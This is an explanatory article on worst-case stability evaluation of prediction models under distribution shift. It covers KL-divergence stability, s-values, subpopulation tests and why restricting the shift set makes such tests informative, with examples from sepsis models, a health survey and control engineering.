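# Worst-case evaluation under distribution shift: when testing against every shift is too conservative, and how to restrict the test

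## What a worst-case stability evaluation measures

A worst-case stability evaluation tests how badly a fixed prediction model or decision rule can perform when the data it is used on differ from its test data. It is part of the study of out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning, and it borrows tools from operations research, statistics and the theory of financial risk. An ordinary test gives the average loss over one sample. A worst-case evaluation uses the same sample to find either the highest average loss that any change in a given set could produce, or the size of the smallest change that would push the average loss past a limit.

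People want such tests because some models pass an ordinary test and then do badly elsewhere. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. (The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not; random guessing scores 0.5.) *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.82 to 0.92 for the model's second version across four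 US health systems. But each system had first fine-tuned the model on its own past records, which removes part of the difference between the hospital that supplied the data and the hospital that uses the model. Drops of this kind are common in medicine. According to *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on patients from outside the original data, and over two-thirds of the studies had not tested their models on such patients.

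A model's performance can also drop over time, even when the location stays the same. In *Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection*, a model's mean score on the same scale fell from 0.845 to 0.715 on the most recent tenth of the recordings. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, trained three classifiers on 2015 answers to a US household health survey to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. On held-out answers from 2015, the error was 14.87% for LightGBM, a package that builds many small decision trees in sequence, 15.03% for logistic regression and 15.29% for a random forest. An analyst with only these averages would have picked LightGBM. But on the surveys of 2016 to 2018, LightGBM's accuracy fell substantially, while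 that of the other two held steady. LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, a variable whose distribution changed sharply over the period.

### Losses, shifts and shift sets

Let R denote the loss of a fixed model on one case. For a classifier, R is usually 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. For other models, it may be a squared error, a sum of money or a waiting time. The expected loss E_P[R] is the average loss over cases from P, the distribution that produced the test data, and the average loss on a test set estimates it. A distribution shift is a difference between P and Q, the distribution of cases the model is used on.

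A joint shift is any change in how often combinations of inputs and outcomes occur. A marginal shift is a change in how often the values of some variables occur, such as more patients over eighty, while everything else depends on those variables in the same way as before. A conditional shift is a change in how one variable depends on others, as when doctors start ordering a blood test for different reasons.

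The shift set is the collection of distributions over which the evaluator takes the worst case. It is also called an uncertainty set, ambiguity set or robustness set. The evaluator has to limit this set in some way. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no model can do well on data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so assessing robustness requires assumptions about the type and degree of the shift.

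### Worst-case loss and stability

An evaluator can fix the size of the shift and look for the damage. The result is the worst-case loss, the highest expected loss of the model over a shift set S:

sup { E_Q[R] : Q in S }

To fix a size one needs a measure of distance between distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a list of cases with weights p under P and q under Q,

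KL(Q||P) = sum over cases of q ln(q/p)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Keeping only one half of a population is a shift of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and keeping only one particular tenth is a shift of about 2.3 nats. One common shift set contains every distribution within a chosen KL divergence of P. Another contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction s of the test population. If nothing else limits the choice of subpopulation, the worst-case loss is the average of the worst fraction s of the losses, which is called conditional value at risk in finance.

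Alternatively the evaluator can fix the damage and look for the size. Choose a loss y that would be just intolerable, and find the smallest shift that raises the expected loss to y. That size is the model's stability, and higher is better:

I_y(P) = inf { KL(Q||P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }

Namkoong and colleagues use this definition. They credit the measure to earlier work by Lemaître and colleagues and by Bachoc and colleagues, and their own 2026 paper in *Operations Research* studies how well anyone can estimate it from data. Yu and colleagues write that "the objectives and constraints swap roles" between worst-case loss and stability. When both use KL divergence to measure the size of a shift, each is the inverse function of the other, so the worst-case loss within a radius of ρ nats reaches y exactly when ρ reaches I_y(P).

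The two measures carry the same information, but Namkoong and colleagues prefer stability. They argue that an engineer can say what error rate or monetary loss is too much, whereas hardly anyone can say how many nats of shift to expect. They compare the approach to the old debate on smoking and lung cancer, in which the causal claim gained credibility because an unrecorded factor would have had to be implausibly strong to explain the association away. Someone still had to judge what strength was implausible, just as someone using stability has to judge whether, say, 0.2 nats is safe enough. Namkoong and colleagues therefore use the number mainly to compare designs with one another.

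Their queueing experiment is such a comparison. They simulated a single server with three types of job and measured the accumulated cost of waiting under three scheduling policies. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had the lowest mean cost, 1,862. A simple index rule, which serves the job whose cost is rising fastest relative to the time it needs, had a mean cost of 1,929, and first-come-first-served had 2,346. With the threshold at twice the learned policy's mean, the index rule was the most stable at 0.212 nats, followed by the learned policy at 0.157 and first-come-first-served at 0.039. When they altered the arrival and service rates in five different ways, the index rule held up markedly better than the learned policy. They warn, however, that stability is a poor guide to differences in performance when the real shift does not resemble the worst-case one.

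They also report that rankings by worst-case loss changed with the size of shift they chose, and count this in favour of stability. This advantage is smaller than it looks because the KL versions of the two measures are inverses, so a change of order at some radius must also appear at some threshold. The order does change at a threshold of 1,929, where the index rule has a stability of zero because its mean cost already equals the threshold, while the learned policy has a little margin left. The ranking looked steady because the thresholds shown ran from 3,000 to 4,000.

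### Computing stability from a list of losses

The definition of stability involves a search over all distributions, which sounds hopeless. A short argument reduces it to a search over one number. Pick some λ ≥ 0 and reweight P so that each case has a weight proportional to exp(λR). The result is an exponential tilt of P towards high losses, here written P_λ: every extra unit of loss multiplies a case's weight by the same factor, exp(λ). For any distribution Q, the logarithm of the ratio of Q to P splits into a part that compares Q with the tilt and a part that compares the tilt with P. Averaging over Q gives

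KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||P_λ) + λ E_Q[R] − log E_P[exp(λR)]

The first term on the right is never negative. So every Q with an expected loss of at least y lies at a divergence of at least λy − log E_P[exp(λR)] from P. The bound becomes an equality when Q is itself the tilt and λ is just large enough to bring its expected loss to y. Hence

I_y(P) = sup over λ of { λy − log E_P[exp(λR)] }

This is the dual form, which Namkoong and colleagues take from a 1976 theorem of Donsker and Varadhan. It also explains the shape of the worst distribution, in which the tilt changes a case's weight only according to its loss, because moving weight between two cases with equal losses would take Q further from P without raising the expected loss.

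The evaluator runs the model on n test cases and records the n losses. For a trial value of λ, the evaluator weights each loss R by exp(λR) and computes the weighted average. This average equals the ordinary test loss at λ = 0 and increases with λ towards the largest of the n losses. The evaluator uses binary search to find the λ at which the average equals y, then substitutes that λ into the dual form, with the unweighted average over the n losses in place of E_P, to get the estimate. After the losses are recorded, the calculation doesn't use the inputs, the outcomes or the model.

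For some loss distributions, stability can be calculated directly, without a search. If losses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, stability is (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The measure can therefore distinguish between models with the same mean loss, since a model with twice the standard deviation of another has a quarter of its stability.

The method has two limits, the first of which is statistical. A high threshold puts most of the weight on the few largest losses in the sample, about which the sample contains little information. For losses with light tails, which include all bounded losses, the estimation error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. For losses whose tails decay only exponentially, it shrinks more slowly once y is large, and Namkoong and colleagues prove that no other estimator can avoid this slowdown.

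The other limit is that stability based on KL divergence covers only reweightings of cases already present, because the divergence is infinite whenever Q gives weight to something that never occurs under P. A kind of patient missing from the test data stays missing however large λ becomes. Namkoong and colleagues argue that this restriction matters little in practice, because they look at the distribution of losses rather than inputs, and losses often have a long continuous range. That is a fair reply when the model makes errors of a familiar size on a new kind of input, but not when its worst errors are larger than any in the test data.

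### A worked example

Take a classifier that gets 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong, and suppose that an error rate of 20% would be intolerable. (The example is illustrative, and its arithmetic comes from no published study.) With losses of 0 and 1 and a test error p, E_P[exp(λR)] is 1 − p + p exp(λ), and the search for λ has an exact answer, exp(λ) = y(1 − p)/(p(1 − y)). Here that is 2.25. After rescaling so that the weights still add up to 1,000, each error counts as 2 cases and each correct answer as 8/9 of a case, which makes 200 errors and 800 correct answers. Substitution into the dual form gives, for any right-or-wrong loss,

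I = y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p))

and for p = 0.1 and y = 0.2,

I = 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(8/9) = 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044 nats

That shift is small compared with discarding half the population, which is a shift of 0.69 nats. By a standard result on rare averages, I also gives an upper bound on the chance that m fresh cases from the unchanged distribution show an average loss of y or more. The bound is exp(−mI), which is about 1.2% for 100 cases, so 20 errors in a batch of 100 would be good evidence that something had changed.

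Among subpopulations that make up at least half of the 1,000 cases, the worst-case loss is an error rate of 20%, which occurs when the subpopulation contains all 100 errors and 400 correct answers. In general, the worst subpopulation of share s has an error rate of p/s, where p is the overall error rate, up to a maximum of 100%. This classifier reaches that maximum when s is one tenth.

With a sample of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is roughly 8.1% to 11.9%. Stability falls from 0.069 to 0.027 nats over that range, so the estimate is not precise to three decimal places.

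### The s-value

Statisticians have a close relative of stability for estimates such as a regression coefficient or the average effect of a treatment. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, start from the observation that a p-value or a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty of sampling from one fixed population, while a finding may fail in the next city because the population there is different. Their measure is the smallest shift that brings an estimate θ to zero, the point at which its sign is about to change, on a scale from 0 to 1:

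s(θ, P) = sup { exp(−KL(Q||P)) : θ(Q) = 0 }

A higher s-value means less stability. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift would eliminate the finding, and a value near 0 means that hardly any shift could. For the mean of a variable Z, the same dual argument gives s = inf over λ of E_P[exp(λZ)]. If Z is the loss minus the threshold y, the s-value is exp(−I_y(P)), so the classifier above has an s-value of 0.957. Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect people to use s-values for ranking, but they suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning if a cut-off is needed. They base this figure on experience and say a proper cut-off would depend on the expected shift.

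Their demonstration uses Anscombe's quartet, four tiny data sets built in 1973 to have nearly the same regression line but very different scatter plots. All four have a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.00217. Their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. By the paper's cut-off of 0.6, the slope in the second set is unstable, which the p-value can't show because it is the same for all four.

### When the answer is conservative

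An evaluation is conservative when it understates how well the model will do because its result depends on shifts that will not occur. Namkoong and colleagues and Gupta and Rothenhäusler both say this of their own measures in the unrestricted form, which allows any reweighting of the whole joint distribution up to a limit on the shift's overall size. Conservatism causes two practical problems.

Testing against every subpopulation leads evaluators to reject sound models. Suppose a hospital requires an error rate below 20% on every subpopulation of share one half. By the formula p/s, every classifier with a test error of 10% or more fails, including one whose error rate stays at 11% in every ward and every year of use. That classifier fails because its error rate is 22% on a half of the population that contains all of its mistakes, even though the wards might never admit such a group.

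It also leaves evaluators unable to rank models. The formula for right-or-wrong losses contains only p and y, so classifiers with the same test error have the same stability whatever variables they depend on. For the three classifiers from the health survey, the formula gives 0.244 nats for LightGBM, 0.240 for logistic regression and 0.234 for the random forest, using their 2015 error rates and a threshold of 44% error. (This calculation is not among the published ones.) The differences are slight, and the order is the same as on the ordinary test, with LightGBM, the model that later failed, in first place. Namkoong and colleagues used the same threshold but allowed only the frequencies of a few core variables, such as the number of home visits, to change. LightGBM then came last, at 0.638 nats, behind the random forest at 0.709 and logistic regression at 0.965. But the random forest and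 logistic regression performed about equally well in the later surveys, and Namkoong and colleagues concede that the restricted measure may still be too conservative to separate models that perform so similarly.

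## Why allowing every shift gives an uninformative answer

The unrestricted test ranked the three health-survey classifiers by accuracy, and it would do the same for any other classifiers scored as right or wrong, because the worst distribution depends only on the losses. Researchers often describe the search for this distribution in terms of an adversary, an imagined opponent who sees the model's losses and then chooses the distribution. The adversary doesn't need to know a patient's age, ward or year of admission to make that choice.

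Suppose a model is marked wrong on two scans, one because the reference diagnosis in the test set is mistaken and the other because the model is weak on elderly patients. The adversary gives both scans the same extra weight. A hospital may well start to admit more elderly patients, but its intake will not shift toward patients whose reference diagnoses are wrong. The resulting worst case is a hospital whose intake depends on which patients this model will misjudge. An unrestricted adversary can also assume that doctors order laboratory tests in ways no real doctor would.

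### With right-or-wrong losses, only the error rate matters

The stability formula for right-or-wrong losses contains the error rate and the threshold but nothing about the inputs, so the test measures only accuracy. This also happens with divergences other than KL.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018, first circulated in 2016) prove the general result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They measure the size of a shift from P to Q by an f-divergence, which is the average over P of a convex function of the ratio of Q to P. Examples are KL divergence and Pearson divergence, which squares the difference between the ratio and 1. They show that, for any f-divergence and any radius, one classifier has a lower worst-case error than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary error, as long as the lower of the two worst-case errors is below 100%.

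With KL divergence, a classifier with a 10% error rate reaches a worst-case error of 100% at a radius of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, where the adversary can discard every example the classifier gets right. At that radius, all classifiers with an error rate of 10% or more tie, so an evaluator learns less from the worst-case test than from plain accuracy. Even at half a nat, every classifier with a 10% error rate has the same worst-case error, just under 50%.

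Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove the counterpart for subpopulations, the p/s rule from the earlier worked example.

This also happens when losses vary in size. A lemma in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) states that if losses are non-negative and at most a fraction s of them are above zero, the average of the worst fraction s equals the overall average divided by s. If several fraud detectors each make a costly mistake in fewer than one case in ten, with costs anywhere between ten dollars and a million, then each detector's average cost over its worst tenth of cases is ten times its overall average. Ranking the detectors by either average therefore gives the same order.

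Zhai and colleagues offer a way out that requires no knowledge of the shift, namely a model that chooses its answer partly at random. They imagine five classifiers, each 90% accurate, whose errors overlap so little that at least four of the five are right on any given case. The combined model draws one of the five at random each time. It is still 90% accurate, but its expected loss on a case is never more than 0.2, so its error on the worst tenth is 20% instead of 100%. Its stability at a threshold of 20% rises from 0.044 to 0.69 nats, because half of the cases now have an expected loss of 0.2 and the adversary must discard all the others. (The stability figures are not in the paper.)

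This is a real gain for someone who fears that all the errors will fall on the same people. But the model still gives a wrong answer one time in ten, and the higher figure does not show whether the model depends on a variable that is about to change. The figure also depends on how the evaluator keeps records. An evaluator who recorded the answers drawn, instead of averaging over the possible draws, would get about 0.044 again.

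### Losses that vary by degree

The collapse usually doesn't happen with losses that vary by degree, such as waiting times and squared errors. For these losses, the unrestricted test gives information beyond the mean, as it did in the queueing experiment, but it can't distinguish a bad model from noisy data. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) demonstrates this with a small regression problem.

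In their example, the input x lies between −1 and 1. In 85% of cases x is positive, and the outcome is x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the other 15% x is negative, and the outcome is exactly −x. The model predicts θx with a single slope θ, so it can't fit both groups. Ordinary training picks θ = 1, which fits the larger, noisy group. The average absolute error is then 0.80 for positive x, all of it unavoidable noise, and 1 for negative x, where the slope has the wrong sign.

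An adversary who may choose any 15% of the cases mainly picks those with large random errors. The average loss in that worst 15% is about 1.90, and three quarters of the cases come from the right-hand side, where the model could not have done better. If the adversary may choose cases only by their value of x, the noise averages out. The worst 15% then has an average loss of about 1.16, and most of its cases come from the left. (The paper does not report these averages, but they follow from its distributions.) Duchi and colleagues compare the unrestricted choice to gerrymandering, because it selects a "group" for its high observed losses even though the expected loss is what matters.

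Their remedy is to let only the distribution of the inputs change. This works in the example because the outcome is still partly random once x is known. Duchi and colleagues note that if the inputs fully determine the outcome, the restricted and unrestricted worst cases are equal. If every photograph has one clearly correct label, for instance, a classifier gets each photograph either right or wrong, and an adversary who can choose photographs freely can choose only the ones it gets wrong. The evaluator then also needs to limit how finely the adversary can choose, either by letting only a few coarse variables change or by requiring similar inputs to have similar weights, as Duchi and colleagues do in their training method.

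### Training against the worst case

Researchers first proposed these worst-case losses largely for training, in the hope of getting models that still perform well after a shift. Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers trained this way are robust. The number of wrong answers is hard to minimise directly because it jumps as the model changes, so training minimises a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. The substitute takes a range of values for each example instead of counting it as right or wrong, so the result about error rates doesn't apply to it directly.

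Hu and colleagues therefore prove two more theorems. The first assumes that the true distribution is known and that the model can be any function. Under these assumptions, which they admit are strong, worst-case training with the usual substitute losses produces the classifier that is optimal for the original training distribution, at least on the inputs to which the worst distribution gives weight. The second covers finite data and realistic models with a single numerical output, including binary classifiers. Wherever worst-case training can settle, ordinary training can also settle if it uses a steeper loss function, one that penalises large errors more heavily. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, so the trained classifier may differ from the ordinary one, but the difference has little to do with robustness to a shift.

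The result about error rates matters more for evaluation, and it requires none of these assumptions. Someone who compares versions of a classifier by unrestricted worst-case error will pick the one with the lowest ordinary error, so the considerable extra work doesn't change the choice.

Hu and colleagues blame two things: the right-or-wrong loss, and an adversary whose weights on different cases have no connection with one another. Users care about right and wrong answers, so the loss has to stay. Hu and colleagues limit the adversary instead. They divide the population into categories z and assume that a shift can change only how common each category is:

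q(x, y | z) = p(x, y | z), while q(z) may differ from p(z)

All cases in a category get the same weight, so the adversary can no longer pick out the errors within it. The user has to supply the categories. They might be the outcome classes themselves, the subtypes of a disease, or the times and places at which someone collected the data, on the theory that data from the same circumstances are likely to "share the same destiny". If Pearson divergence measures the size of the shift and the radius δ is not too large, the worst-case error is

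R + √δ × (standard deviation of the categories' error rates)

where R is the ordinary error rate and larger categories count for more in the standard deviation. Two classifiers with the same R now get different results if one of them makes most of its errors in a small category.

Experiments by Hu and colleagues show that the structured and unrestricted measures can disagree. On the Adult data set, where the task is to predict income from census records, a linear classifier had an error rate of 15.3% with ordinary training and 18.7% when trained against changes in the proportions of the two income classes. When any shift within half a nat is allowed, the worst-case errors of these two classifiers are about 59% and 64%, so the ordinary classifier does better. (Hu and colleagues left these worst-case figures out because their theorem makes them redundant.) When only the class proportions may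 change, the ordinary classifier does worse, with a worst-case error of 30.4% compared with 19.1% for the other.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hu and colleagues used the same kind of reweighting to train the second classifier and to score it. The experiment also doesn't address whether real shifts resemble changes in class proportions. Structured training didn't always help, either. On a set of satellite images, it raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% and left the structured worst-case error almost unchanged (39.6% against 39.5%).

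### Three groups of patients

An illustrative example, with arithmetic not taken from any published study, shows where the unrestricted figure comes from. A hospital's diagnostic model is wrong for 5% of patients with no chronic illness, 10% of those with one, and 40% of those with several. These groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of patients, respectively. The overall error rate is therefore 10%, and the hospital regards 20% as intolerable. Both rates are the same as in the earlier worked example, so the unrestricted stability is again 0.044 nats.

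The shift of that size gives each error a weight of 2 and each correct answer a weight of 8/9. In a test set of 1,000 patients, the three groups contain 30, 30 and 40 errors. After the reweighting, patients with several illnesses make up 13.3% of the total, only slightly more than before, but the error rates within the groups rise to 10.6%, 20% and 60%. The change in the mix of groups accounts for only 0.006 of the 0.044 nats. The rest comes from giving more weight, within each group, to the patients the model gets wrong.

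Now suppose that only the mix of the three groups can change. All patients in a group then get the same weight, so the calculation uses the group's error rate as the loss. The exponential tilt multiplies each group's share by exp(λ × error rate), then rescales the shares to sum to 1. The overall error reaches 20% at λ ≈ 5.33, where the groups make up 36.6%, 23.9% and 39.4% of patients. The size of this shift is 0.306 nats, about seven times the unrestricted figure.

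Hospital staff can use this answer because they can judge whether patients with several chronic illnesses could rise from a tenth of admissions to nearly two fifths. A new geriatric unit might cause that, but an ordinary winter probably wouldn't. It is much harder to estimate how likely errors are to double in all three groups at once while the patients otherwise stay nearly the same.

The difference also appears when the hospital tests subpopulations. If a subpopulation can be any tenth of the patients, the worst one has an error rate of 100%. If it can differ from the whole only in its mix of groups, the worst tenth is the group with several illnesses, which has an error rate of 40%. For subpopulations of one half, the worst error rates are 20% and 15%, so the model fails a requirement of less than 20% under the first test but passes it under the second.

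Comparing the classifier just described (A) with two others for the same hospital shows the effect on rankings. B is better than A on the two easier groups and worse on the hardest, and C has the same error rate on every group.

| Classifier | Error by group | Overall error | Stability, any shift (nats) | Stability, group mix only (nats) | Worst tenth, any | Worst tenth, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
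| A | 5%, 10%, 40% | 10.0% | 0.044 | 0.306 | 100% | 40% |
| B | 3%, 8%, 45% | 8.7% | 0.061 | 0.273 | 87% | 45% |
| C | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10.0% | 0.044 | no mix reaches 20% | 100% | 10% |

The unrestricted test ranks B first because B is the most accurate, and it can't separate A from C. When only the mix may change, B is the least stable of the three and C is unaffected. C could still do worse under other shifts. For example, if a new treatment changed what the illnesses look like in the records, the error rates within the groups could rise, and the last two stability figures for A and B would also be too optimistic.

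An evaluator can test such changes without new data. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) describes a way to do this for two demographic groups. The evaluator keeps the model fixed and multiplies the weight of each group's test cases by the group's assumed future share divided by its present share. The paper applies the method to the Adult data and to COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records. The method works even though the tested models don't receive the group as an input, because the evaluator needs to know the groups only in the test data.

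### An earlier case in control engineering

Control engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. An autopilot's designer works from a mathematical model of the aircraft and needs to know how wrong that model can be before the feedback loop becomes unstable. Engineers put the known part of the system in a matrix M and the unknown errors in a matrix Δ. The loop can become unstable when I − MΔ is singular (has zero determinant), where I is the identity matrix. The size of Δ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The safety margin is the size of the smallest Δ that makes I − MΔ singular, just as the stability of a prediction model is the size of the smallest change that makes it fail.

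John Doyle's 1982 paper *Analysis of Feedback Systems with Structured Uncertainties* dealt with the fact that this margin can be far too pessimistic when Δ may be any matrix. A two-by-two case is enough to show it. Writing each matrix row by row, let

M = [[0, 100], [0, 0]]

and take Δ = [[0, 0], [0.01, 0]], which has a size of 0.01. The product MΔ is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], so I − MΔ is [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and its determinant is zero. Judged by this margin, the system can't tolerate an error of one part in a hundred.

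But suppose the two unknown errors belong to separate components, say a fuel valve and a rudder motor, and each affects only its own signal. Then Δ must be diagonal, with entries a and b. I − MΔ becomes [[1, −100b], [0, 1]], whose determinant is 1 for every a and b, so no error in the valve or the motor, however large, makes the matrix singular. The dangerous Δ of size 0.01 requires a connection between the two components that the aircraft doesn't have.

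Doyle's solution was the structured singular value, usually written μ. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest Δ that has the permitted structure and makes I − MΔ singular, or zero if there is no such Δ. For the matrix above, μ is 100 when Δ may be anything and 0 when Δ must be diagonal. An engineer can usually read the permitted structure off a diagram of the system, but someone evaluating a prediction model rarely has such a diagram and has to rely on what people know about the hospital, survey or market that produces the data. That knowledge is less certain, so a large gain in the stability figure from ruling out shifts is only as trustworthy as the reasons for ruling them out.

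### The health survey in detail

The health-survey study compares a restricted test with shifts that really happened. Namkoong and colleagues had 396 variables for each low-income person in the 2015 data. In the 2022 version of the paper, they allowed the distribution of only ten core variables to change, and kept the conditional distribution of everything else given those ten fixed. Their list names only nine: sex, enrolment in Medicaid (the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes), years of education, whether the person's health was excellent, weekly working hours, overnight hospital stays, home visits by health professionals, whether the person was looking for work, and whether the person had retired.

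The loss that enters the stability calculation is then the expected error among people with the same core values Z:

R(Z) = E[loss | Z]

Namkoong and colleagues estimated this quantity with a second model, because the data seldom contain enough people with the same combination of values to measure it directly. They split the 2015 data at random and used 80% to train each classifier and 10% to calibrate its probabilities. They trained a random forest on another 5% to predict from the core variables whether the classifier would be wrong, then computed stability from its predictions on the remaining 5%. Two people with the same values of the core variables get the same predicted loss, even if the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other, so the adversary can't pick out individual errors.

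Namkoong and colleagues set the threshold at an error rate of 0.44064, about three times LightGBM's error on held-out data from 2015. The restricted test correctly put LightGBM last, whereas the unrestricted formula had put it first. A badly placed cut-off between "visit" and "no visit", which they had set at a probability of 0.5 for all three classifiers, doesn't fully explain LightGBM's decline. LightGBM also did worse in the later years on the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, and the distribution of its predicted probabilities changed far more than the other two classifiers' distributions did.

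The gaps between the restricted figures are less convincing. The random forest's 0.709 nats is much closer to LightGBM's 0.638 than to logistic regression's 0.965, yet the random forest performed like logistic regression in the later surveys. Estimation error could partly explain this mismatch, in addition to the conservatism that Namkoong and colleagues concede, because the figures have no confidence intervals, rest on a twentieth of the 2015 data, and depend on how well the auxiliary random forest predicts errors. This is also a single study of three classifiers in which only one clearly failed, and a random guess would have picked that one a third of the time.

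The choice of core variables also matters. In the 2024 revision, Namkoong and colleagues start from a longer list that adds, among other things, the family's spending on medical care and the number of months without insurance. LightGBM is again the least stable, at thresholds from 30% to 50%. They move the ten-variable list to a second analysis, which they present as an example of the method's limits because of the gap it shows between the other two classifiers. The result for LightGBM therefore held under both lists, but both include the number of home visits, the variable behind its failure. An analyst in 2015 who had left that variable out might not have noticed the problem. Namkoong and colleagues list a principled way of selecting the variables as a topic for future research.

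At the end of the 2022 version, Namkoong and colleagues call more broadly for a stability measure over a structured set of shifts that the evaluator builds from domain knowledge. The set they have in mind depends on the application. When a prediction model moves to a new place or population, the demographic make-up often changes, so the set should include changes in the frequencies of demographic variables. In studies of cause and effect, the usual worry is an unrecorded factor that alters how the loss depends on the recorded variables, and a set that contains only demographic changes would miss it completely.

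## Deciding whether to restrict the test at all

Any restriction on the set of shifts can exclude the one that later happens, as a list without home visits would have done in the health survey. Some evaluators therefore keep the set as broad as possible and accept a pessimistic result, which is the right choice in some settings.

### Groups that nobody lists

Evaluators usually look for uneven performance by testing the model on a list of groups, such as men, women and each age band. Such a list misses groups defined by a combination of traits. *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2021) describes a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied widely across combinations of age and race, which could not be seen from the results for age or race alone. In *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, one model was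 right 92.3% of the time overall but only 65.9% of the time in its worst combined subgroup.

Instead of using the list, Li and colleagues have the evaluator choose some attributes Z, such as age, race and income, and a minimum share s of the population. The shift set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least that share and differs from the whole only in its mix of Z. If R(Z) is again the expected loss among cases with the same attributes, the worst-case loss is the average of R(Z) over the fraction s of the population where R(Z) is highest. Li and colleagues call this measure deliberately conservative, because it has to cover shifts that nobody anticipated.

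As in the health-survey study, a second model estimates R(Z). The evaluator trains it on one half of the data, applies it to the other half, averages the highest fraction s of the predicted losses, and repeats with the halves swapped. Errors in the second model carry over into this average, so Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in a longer version of the paper, correct it by adding the average gap between observed and predicted loss among the selected cases. The result is roughly the average observed loss for those cases. With this correction, the estimation error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, even if the second model improves more slowly.

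This use of the worst case doesn't depend on a future shift, because the patients in the worst twentieth are already in the test data. If the model performs badly for them, it harms them now. Li and colleagues appeal to the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle judges an arrangement by how well the worst-off group fares.

Li and colleagues' largest experiment used satellite images, which a model had to sort into 62 types of building or land use. They imagined an analyst choosing among four models with only images from 2002 to 2013. Three of the models were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from CLIP, a model trained on far more images, with captions.

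| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Average loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

The models had similar accuracy on the older images. DenseNet IRM had the best average loss on those images but the lowest accuracy on the later ones. CLIP WiSE-FT did best in the worst-case test on the older images, by a margin that grew as the subpopulations got smaller, and it also did best on the later images. Testing each region and each year separately would have revealed little, because performance on the older images was similar across regions and across years but varied substantially across combinations of the two.

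The trial was not blind, because Li and colleagues included CLIP WiSE-FT after other researchers had found it robust, and they tuned it to match its rivals' accuracy and average loss. The set of shifts was also restricted to changes in an image's location, region, year and cloud cover, with land-use class added in a second analysis. The experiment therefore supports using a set that is broad within chosen attributes, but provides no evidence for using one that lets the adversary pick individual errors.

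### What a very broad search can't decide

The method was less informative about warfarin, where Li and colleagues let every recorded feature of the 4,788 patients vary, a choice described in the longer paper as "extra conservative". They compared linear regression with three other common methods, and for all four the squared error on the worst 5% of patients was about six times the average. This is a reason to prefer linear regression, the simplest of the four, since the more complex methods gained nothing even on those patients, but a hospital can't judge from it whether any of the four is good enough to use.

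A ratio of that size can also arise when no group is worse off than another. If every patient's prediction error followed the same normal distribution, an adversary who could pick individual patients could still choose a 5% whose average squared error is 5.6 times the overall average. (This calculation is in neither version of the paper.) Averaging over patients with similar features should remove this effect, but how well it does depends on the second model, and 5% of this data set is only about 240 people.

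A bound that every candidate model fails is no help in making a decision, and sometimes no candidate could have met it. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that the best achievable performance differs between groups of patients, so a high loss in one group may mean that its outcomes are harder to predict. None of the training methods it compared consistently did better than ordinary training on the worst-performing group.

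A search without a list can also find groups that reflect the model's own mistakes. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex and camera angle. When they used software to cluster the X-rays by visual features and the model's predictions, accuracy across the resulting 15 groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. But the worst group was defined by the model calling its X-rays positive, and the model correctly cleared only 2% of the people in it who did not have an enlarged heart. Nothing outside the model makes such a group more common. Another weak group contained many patients with pacemakers, and a hospital could well receive more of them, though only 200 test images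 had a label for pacemakers.

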